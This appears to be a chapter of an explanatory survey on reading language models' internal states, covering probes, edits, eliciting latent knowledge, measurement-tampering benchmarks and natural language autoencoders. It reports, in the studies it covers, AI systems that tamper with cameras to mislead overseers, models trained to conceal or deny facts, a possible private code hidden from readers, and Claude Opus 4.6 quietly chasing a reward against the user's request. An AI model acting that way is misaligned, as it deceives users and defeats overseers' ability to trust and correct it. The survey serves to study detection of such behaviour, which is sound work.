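In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the internal states of models trained on both images and text. They took the difference between a model's average states for text and for images, then removed this direction while the model worked on text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written directions around a grid fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6. None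 of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a matched model trained only on text, removing the same direction lowered navigation accuracy by 2 points.

BAGEL, another of the models, has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. Removing the direction for the generation pathway harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than control tasks. In the understanding pathway, a probe on the corresponding direction was right 73% of the time, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial tasks. Removing 16 directions at once harmed the control tasks more (32.3 points) than the spatial ones (19.7 points).

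BAGEL may still use the spatial information in its understanding pathway, but in a form that these edits can't separate from everything else. In the larger model Chameleon-30B, edits had no effect at first because the researchers had estimated the direction without passing real images through the model. When they used real images, removing the new direction harmed navigation by 33.2 points more than it harmed the control task. So an edit, like a probe, can fail because of the direction the researchers chose. The successful edit to BAGEL also lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 53.6 points, so it was less selective than it looks.

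Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruit names on a hidden grid. They gave language models a long list of the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. The models then saw a few pairs of fruits that were two steps apart in a particular direction, and had to apply the same move to another fruit.

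Some prompts began with up to 32 worked examples, each on a grid with the fruits in different places. Probes identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with or without these examples, but the models answered more accurately with them.

The researchers then erased the map from the internal states over 20 rounds, each time retraining the probe and removing what it found. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, with edits of the same size. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples. The examples also moved the map into different directions, so a probe trained on prompts with examples could not read the map from prompts that lacked them. Matsutani and colleagues say the models still use the map only partially, and that some of the improvement came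 from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates.

### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit depends on a map between a network's internal states and the researcher's variables. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can make edits succeed even in a network with random weights. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, a successful edit is no evidence that the network represents their variables.

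The Othello experiments illustrate both sides of this dilemma. The first linear probes failed to find a representation of the board, and the first edits relied on a nonlinear probe. The evidence that the model represents the board is much stronger now that a simple addition to its internal state has the same effect as those edits.

Edits can also push a network outside its normal range. Suppose the corridor robot has a safety rule that cuts the motor whenever *z* exceeds 10, because the corridor is only 10 metres long. If an engineer adds 6 to *z* at 5 metres, the robot stops at once. The engineer might conclude that *z* controls the brakes, even though *z* never exceeds 10 when the lamp is off. Chawla and colleagues warn that changing all eight layers at once, as they did for the board, may be a stronger edit than necessary. To guard against this problem, Tiwari and colleagues checked that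 removing the features high on both lists shrank the activation by only about 6%, and that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

Even a small, selective edit does not show what a state represents. Adding 1 to *z* makes the robot stop a metre early whether *z* stands for its position or for half the light reading. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the edits to Othello-GPT to confirm that its board representation has a causal role, which seems right, but they do not show what it represents. A program generated the 20 million training games without a physical board. The network could represent the discs in that program's record of the game, or only the moves that can still follow. Flipping a disc changes both, so the edits fit either description.

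The edits also do not show that a representation is normally accurate. Each edit gave Othello-GPT a board that did not match the game in the prompt, and the network predicted moves from this false board about as well as from the true one. The evidence that its board is usually right comes from the probes, because the researchers could compare the probes' readings with the actual position after every move.

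## Experiments that compare models with a known world

Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can replay a list of moves and check a probe's reading of the board. In other experiments, researchers also know the right answer before they examine the network, because they built a small world or planted a fact in the model. Some of these experiments test whether a readout is still correct when the sensors no longer show the facts. In others, researchers infer from a model's behaviour what map or physical law it seems to have learned.

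### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, describes the problem behind the first group of experiments. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

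Some sequences lead to a good video because they protect the diamond, while others may lead to the same video because the camera no longer shows what is in the room. To predict the video in the second case, the predictor would probably have to represent what had happened to the camera. Its internal states may therefore already contain the information people want, and the problem is how to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to output it.

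The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, using their answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into an answer about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people are right, as they are in the training cases, so training does not favour the direct translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

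The corridor robot can illustrate this if we give its network a second input, *b*, which is 1 when the lamp is on. The network now has enough information to work out the robot's position, (*x* − 3*b*)/2. An engineer trains a reporter while the lamp is off, using labels from a person who watches only the light meter.

| Position | Lamp | Light reading *x* | Human simulator: *x*/2 | Direct translator: (*x* − 3*b*)/2 |
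|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | off | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5.5 metres | off | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 metres | on | 11 | 5.5 | 4 |

During training *b* is always 0, so the two rules always give the same answer. Ridge regression would produce the wrong one, because a weight on *b* would add to the penalty without reducing the training error. In a large network the direct translation might be the easier rule to learn, because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of favouring direct translation and argued that none was guaranteed to succeed.

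This is an engineering version of the choice between distal and proximal content. The direct translator's answer depends on the diamond, while the human simulator's depends on what reaches the person watching. The original robot had only one light reading, so no readout of its state could have distinguished the two. Here the predictor may well have both pieces of information, but it is uncertain which one the reporter passes on.

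Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers. One proposal was therefore to reward reporters whose answers differ between such worlds. This would rule out the human simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant difference in the predictor's state.

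More cameras would also help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them because a more capable system might find actions that affect every camera at once.

### When every measurement is wrong together

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to study this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has several measurements and a true answer. The measurements always match the true answer in the "trusted" examples, but in the "untrusted" ones they are sometimes all "yes" when the true answer is "no". The researchers call these cases fake positives. A detection method can learn from the measurements but has no access to the true answers, which the researchers use only for scoring.

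In one dataset, each example is a short program that begins with a diamond object in a list. Later lines may remove it, and three checks at the end look for signs that it is there. Running the program shows whether the diamond is still in the list. In another dataset, the task is to judge whether a piece of code is correct, given some tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers might instead double the first. It passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, but it returns 2 for 1 + 2.

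The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In one of the better methods, researchers trained a probe to recognise examples in which the measurements contradicted each other, which suggests that something has interfered with at least one of them. They then used the probe on examples in which all the measurements agreed.

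Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper describes their performance in one place as close to that of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another as well short of it. A probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect on a set of stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor, and no method came close to it. Some baselines scored below 0.5 on these stories, so what they had learned from the trusted stories tended to give wrong answers on the others. No method made much progress on the code dataset, where the networks could not predict the test results well.

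The researchers wrote the interference by hand, and an AI system looking for its own way to produce good measurements might do something quite different. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers, to save money. A high score on that dataset would mean agreement with GPT-4 about fiction, so the stories are a rather weak kind of known world.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used models they had deliberately trained to answer unreliably. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when the name was Bob, one model would accept a sum only if its first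 digit was one too high, and another would say that a city was in the northern hemisphere if it was in the eastern one.

The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts. In those prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. In Bob's prompts, the two answers differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, even though the model's output was wrong. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

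Mallen and colleagues measured this against a floor, the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method compared a model's activations when the prompt ended with each of the two possible answers, and it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was then 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

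Probes trained without labels did worse. They used a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, and recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test. The two methods of this kind fell to 15% and 36% when Bob's prompts were added to their training data, even though they could use those prompts without labels.

These are good results for direct translation, at least in models of up to 12 billion weights, but the conditions were favourable. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, and a single cue triggered them. Each model had also learned to give the correct answers for Alice, so the researchers could be confident that it contained the information they were looking for. In the diamond example, by contrast, nobody has trained the predictor to output the diamond's location in the cases that matter.

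### Planted secrets

In a later experiment, described in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Interpretability methods recovered it, but so did methods that used only the model's answers, so finding the word did not require examining the model's internals.

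In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model had learned to treat the user as female and to deny having any information about the user's gender. During the denial, its internal states still carried strong signals for "female". The researchers found these signals partly by taking a state from a middle layer and applying the step that normally turns the last layer's state into next-word probabilities.

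A model's denial can also mean that the information is gone, which is what developers want when they train a model to forget something dangerous. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a police technique that looks for signs that a suspect recognises a detail of the crime. Its probe measures a recognition signal in a model's activations and does not require the true answer. The signal remained when models concealed what they had learned, and fell to the level of unfamiliar items when training had removed the information. This helps developers distinguish concealment from forgetting, but it does not show that the model is right, because a model might also recognise a popular falsehood.

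How well these elicitation methods work depends heavily on how the researchers hid the fact. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that every elicitation method tried on its test model failed, and describes the model as substantially harder than earlier ones. Methods may have succeeded on the earlier models partly because those models were easy.

### A street map from taxi routes

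All of these methods compare a known fact with either a readout of a model's internal states or its answers to questions. Another approach is to work out what a model's behaviour implies about the world, without examining its internal states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a version of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street.

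Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers, the usual kind of language model, on directions between them, such as "north, north-west, east". One model learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random walks through the streets. Given a new start and destination, the models produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

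Legal moves are weaker evidence than they seem that a model has an internal map of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

They therefore designed two stricter tests. On a plain grid, going north and then east leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so a driver with a given destination has the same legal continuations after either route. The compression test measures how often the model treats two such routes alike. The distinction test uses routes that have reached different corners or are headed for different destinations, and measures how many of the differences in their legal continuations the model captures. The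 researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, and counted how many routes remained legal to the end.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Legal routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
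| Varied shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The model that found shortest routes almost perfectly was nearly useless once a tenth of its turns went wrong. The random-walk model, whose training data covered many more unusual places, was far more robust but still failed the compression test half the time.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They generated 6,400 routes and added whatever streets the routes required. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's, so occasional random errors in following a good map did not explain the model's distorted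 one.

They found a similar pattern in the large language models of the time. When the clues in a puzzle determined which of three people sat in which seat, GPT-4 always solved it. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time.

### Inside the taxi model

Illegal turns in a model's routes could come from an incorrect internal street map or from an error in tracking position on a correct one. The routes alone would not show which, so *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the internals of the random-walk model.

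The researchers found a distinct direction in the model's internal states for nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy on new routes. To test whether the model also represented streets, they inserted the signal for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's signal grew most. The correct intersection's signal grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

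The model also used these signals. When the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next move was the one that would complete the trip from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. That is a lenient standard, but the result would be hard to explain if the model did not use the map. A separate signal encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal moves but could rarely reach distant destinations.

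Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to crowding. The network packs the directions for thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the directions overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intersection A has the direction (1, 0) and intersection B has (0.6, 0.8). The taxi is at A, and the state includes some noise, (0, 2).

| Signal for A | Internal state | Reading along A | Reading along B |
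|---|---|---|---|
| strong (10) | (10, 2) | 10 | 7.6 |
| weak (3) | (3, 2) | 3 | 3.4 |

When the signal is weak, the model continues as if the taxi were at B. This often does no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions. But when B allows different turns, the model may send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise prevented many of the illegal turns.

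The compression score also reflected errors that the model made after the continuation began, on long and unusual journeys. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the model's internal state after each route indicated the correct shared intersection. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score dropped from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model had hardly ever lost its place by the time the continuation began.

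So the conclusion that this model was very far from recovering the street map was too strong. The random errors in the control were a poor substitute for the errors of a navigator that confuses one intersection with another. But the behavioural tests did find a real weakness, which would matter to a passenger whichever part of the network caused it. The random-walk model was also the best of the three. The shortest-route models failed after far fewer detours, and their maps may well be worse.

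Training also affects the result. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the taxi data to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This encourages the model to summarise the journey so far in a single state, and it produced better scores and a more realistic implied map.

### Kepler or Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and the distance between them:

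*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were highly accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task, predicting force, and looked at how it generalised. If the network already represents the masses, distances and velocities in Newton's theory, a few examples should be enough for it to learn any simple quantity that depends on them. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searched for formulas to fit them returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not include distance. The same procedure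 recovered the correct law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

The strange formulas vividly illustrate the network's bad predictions, but they aren't laws that anyone found inside it. A formula search returns a formula for any data it is given. The better-supported finding is that learning to predict orbits had not prepared the network to predict forces.

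Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The masses within a solar system are constant, so a model could have used Newton's law to calculate the missing values from a single example. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they tested only five solar systems. All three models are also now far behind the best ones.

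In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the original failure. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It had to learn this from the data, and did so only roughly. The researchers instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

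| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The arithmetic of motion helps to explain this. If positions are recorded at short, equal intervals Δ*t*, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

For example, a dropped ball falls about 5 metres in the first second. With an acceleration of 10 metres per second per second, the formula gives a distance of 2 × 5 − 0 + 10 = 20 metres after two seconds, which is correct. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The network with 100 positions also made better predictions, because noise in a few positions matters less when there are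 many.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler world, in which every sun had the same mass, and relied on linear probes without testing whether the networks used the information the probes found. Even so, their result makes the 2025 finding seem weaker evidence that the network lacked a world model. Planets move in ellipses, so a network that represents the ellipse represents something true about the orbit, though not what a physicist would need to calculate a force.

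Both studies could test only for a description that the researchers had chosen in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for an alternative description in networks trained on Othello. After a little further training to output the whole board, a network often produced a board with some discs wrong but the right set of legal moves, so it may have been grouping together boards that allow the same moves. But the Othello transformer had also learned a good deal about the board. In the same paper, it could learn to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never trained on the game.

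### Facts that nobody can check

Each of these experiments needs known correct answers. Vafa and colleagues had a street map, Roger and colleagues could run the programs, and Cywiński and colleagues had chosen the secret word. With known answers, researchers can establish that a particular network holds a fact its output contradicts, or that a readout goes wrong when a sensor does. But the readouts matter most for questions that people can't answer. Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody can run the experiment on those questions, because there would be no correct answers to score the probe against.

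They instead use questions with known answers and keep the hard ones out of the probe's training. This tests whether a probe trained on easy questions also works on harder ones. Applying the results to questions that nobody can answer is an extrapolation, because every question tested had a known answer.

The human simulator makes this worse, because a reporter could pass every test a laboratory can devise and still be one. The tests could include cases in which the camera misled the people watching, but the laboratory could score those cases only because someone had better evidence, such as a second camera or the program's code. A reporter that simulated a person with all of that evidence would also pass. Better tests therefore rule out simulators of poorly informed people, but not a simulator of the best-informed person who helped to write the answer key. That simulator would differ from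 a truthful reporter only on the questions that this person would get wrong.

One response is to change the training, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes. Developers train the model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is, hoping that in use it will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so this method also depends on extrapolation.

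Another approach is to look for unusual internal processing instead of trying to extract the answer. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes this for the diamond. In ordinary cases, the model predicts video of a diamond because there is one in the vault. If it predicts the same video for a different reason, its internal processing should look different, and a detector could pick this up without any labels for the difficult cases. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on their quirky models. They recorded normal activity on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They did less well on question sets where Bob's answers differed little from Alice's, which suggests that they were detecting more than the name in the prompt.

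A detector that flags departures from normal might flag sound plans as well as deceptive ones. If the system found a new and effective way to protect the diamond, the predictor would also arrive at its prediction of a visible diamond in an unfamiliar way. Someone would still have to find out whether the diamond was there.

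## When one model is used to read another

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, so someone has to suspect that a network records latitude, or the owner of an Othello disc, before a probe can find it. When nobody knows what a network has learned, researchers want a tool that can find things they did not think to look for. The most flexible of these tools are themselves networks, trained on the first network's activations. The researcher then reads the second network instead of the first, which adds another step between the world and the researcher.

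### Lists of features

The sparse autoencoder, which Tiwari and colleagues used in their study of deceptive answers, is a fairly simple example. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input from a restricted code. A sparse one is restricted by a penalty for using many features at once. This penalty can separate signals that overlap inside a model, like those for the crowded intersections in the taxi model.

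Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the features have no names at first. A person or another model names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers then test whether the name predicts when the feature will be active. As with a probe's label, though, the feature may respond to something that only occurs alongside what it is named after.

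Interventions are a better check. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature named "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to a second network trained to imitate Claude, but the new answer came from Claude itself, so a badly misleading imitation would probably have failed the test. This work takes a lot of human effort for every prompt, so researchers want a tool that describes an activation in words.

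### From activation to English and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, describes a model's activations in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take two copies of the model they want to study. They train one, the activation verbaliser, to describe an activation in words, and the other, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from those words alone.

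```
activation h --(verbaliser)--> text --(reconstructor)--> rebuilt activation ĥ
```

The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the original model, reads the passages and outputs a list of numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

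loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to a closer reconstruction more likely. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. This is the same idea as the R² of a probe. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

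An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation where it expects a word. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries, which usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned from Claude. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

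Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. It does not require the text to be true either. Suppose we train such a pair on the corridor robot, and the verbaliser always adds 2 metres. When *z* is 4, it writes "The robot is at 6 metres", and the reconstructor subtracts 2 and returns 4. The FVE is a perfect 1, although every sentence is false. Further training would not correct either model, because their errors cancel out.

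The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. But this test can't detect false statements, because a false statement such as "The robot is at 6 metres" keeps its meaning in French just as a true one does.

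### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", normally ending the second with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the line break.

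With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

The edit might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random edit had less effect.

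Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the edit works like adding a line to the prompt that even numbers lose points. That would change the answers whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards some output. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

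Even a fully successful edit supports only the claim the researchers changed. The explanation of the couplet also contained invented lines of verse, which were in both versions of the text, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other would have removed most of their effect.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Such inventions, which researchers call confabulations, are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations from the Opus 4.6 verbaliser against the passages Claude had been reading. The passages supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about details. Many of the false claims were close to the passage's content. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring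 tokens were more likely to be true.

The smaller open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for such models. For each autoencoder, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in its explanations. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation from a verbaliser for Qwen gave three wrong names. The explanations still carried a lot of information. A language model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

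*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that tested whether training on reconstruction corrects false statements left over from the warm start. The researchers trained one verbaliser normally and gave another a warm start on false statements that Claude had written about each passage. A judge model then decided how many of each verbaliser's claims were plausible, meaning true as far as anyone could tell from the passage.

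| | Normal warm start | Warm start on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second version reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal version, training made the explanations less truthful. One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last words of a passage correctly, even when it was making things up, and those words matter a great deal for the reconstruction.

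The main training could remove habits learned in the warm start. In another run, Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to do the same, but the main training removed the sentence within 100 steps because it was identical for every activation and took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training kept thousands of false sentences that did help to distinguish one activation from another.

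These researchers used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 version made many more true claims, although its FVE was lower, at about 0.61. The two teams used different judges, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but FVE is clearly a poor guide to how much of an explanation is true. Findings on the effect of longer training also differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstructions improved.

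Šekrst and Geld explain how a false explanation can still allow good reconstruction, since a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, if a witness tells the police to look for a tall man with a red umbrella, they may find the right man even if the umbrella was orange.

Denamganaï measured this gap on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the explanation whose activation was closest to the real one won. An activation's own explanation beat explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model falsify one claim in each explanation, for example by changing a question about trademarks into one about copyright. The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, and with just 35 conversations, the margin of error includes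 the 50% expected from guessing. Light paraphrases that kept every claim the same moved the reconstruction away from the real activation by 1.78 degrees on average, compared with 0.06 degrees for one false claim.

One weakness of this result, which Denamganaï acknowledges, is that the experiment treats the original explanation as true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released version for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. Some of the claims that Denamganaï altered to make them false were therefore probably false already, which would pull the result towards 50%. The finding that reconstruction responds more to wording than to truth depends less on this assumption.

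Lek and colleagues also show that the reconstruction score can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that truthfully says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the reconstructor has to output a single guess, and if all activations have length 1, its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the activations that are still possible. The average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), and so is the average of all four. The error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbaliser gains nothing by giving it. Lek and colleagues tried a different reward, based on how much an explanation helps to remove noise from an activation. It kept the explanations informative and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, though it did not eliminate them.

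One practical response is to judge each claim in an explanation separately, by whether it is true of the activation, rather than treat a good reconstruction as a test of the whole explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes this approach.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is a language model, so its output can draw on its own knowledge as well as the activation it reads. If it describes an activation as representing Paris as the capital of France, that fact may come from the activation, or the verbaliser may have detected "France" and supplied the rest. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalisers provide any information that a person could not get from the input text.

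Li and colleagues studied two older methods. One trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations from a whole passage, and the other inserts a single activation into an untrained copy of the model. Earlier researchers had evaluated both on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model received the original text and the question, but no activations.

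| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained copy | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched the trained verbaliser on most tasks when it used activations from the whole passage. A good score on these questions therefore shows only that the activations still contain the text.

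In a stricter test, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbalisers had not been trained on these facts, so they could answer correctly only by reading them from the target model's activations, but neither method gave a correct answer.

They then trained the verbaliser, but not the target model, on the invented people, so a faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report. Across the six kinds of question, the trained verbaliser was right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned about these people. The untrained method scored 37% and 35% respectively. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were lucky guesses. But accuracy was almost the same whether or not the target model had learned the facts, which is a serious failing in a method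 meant to reveal what that model has learned.

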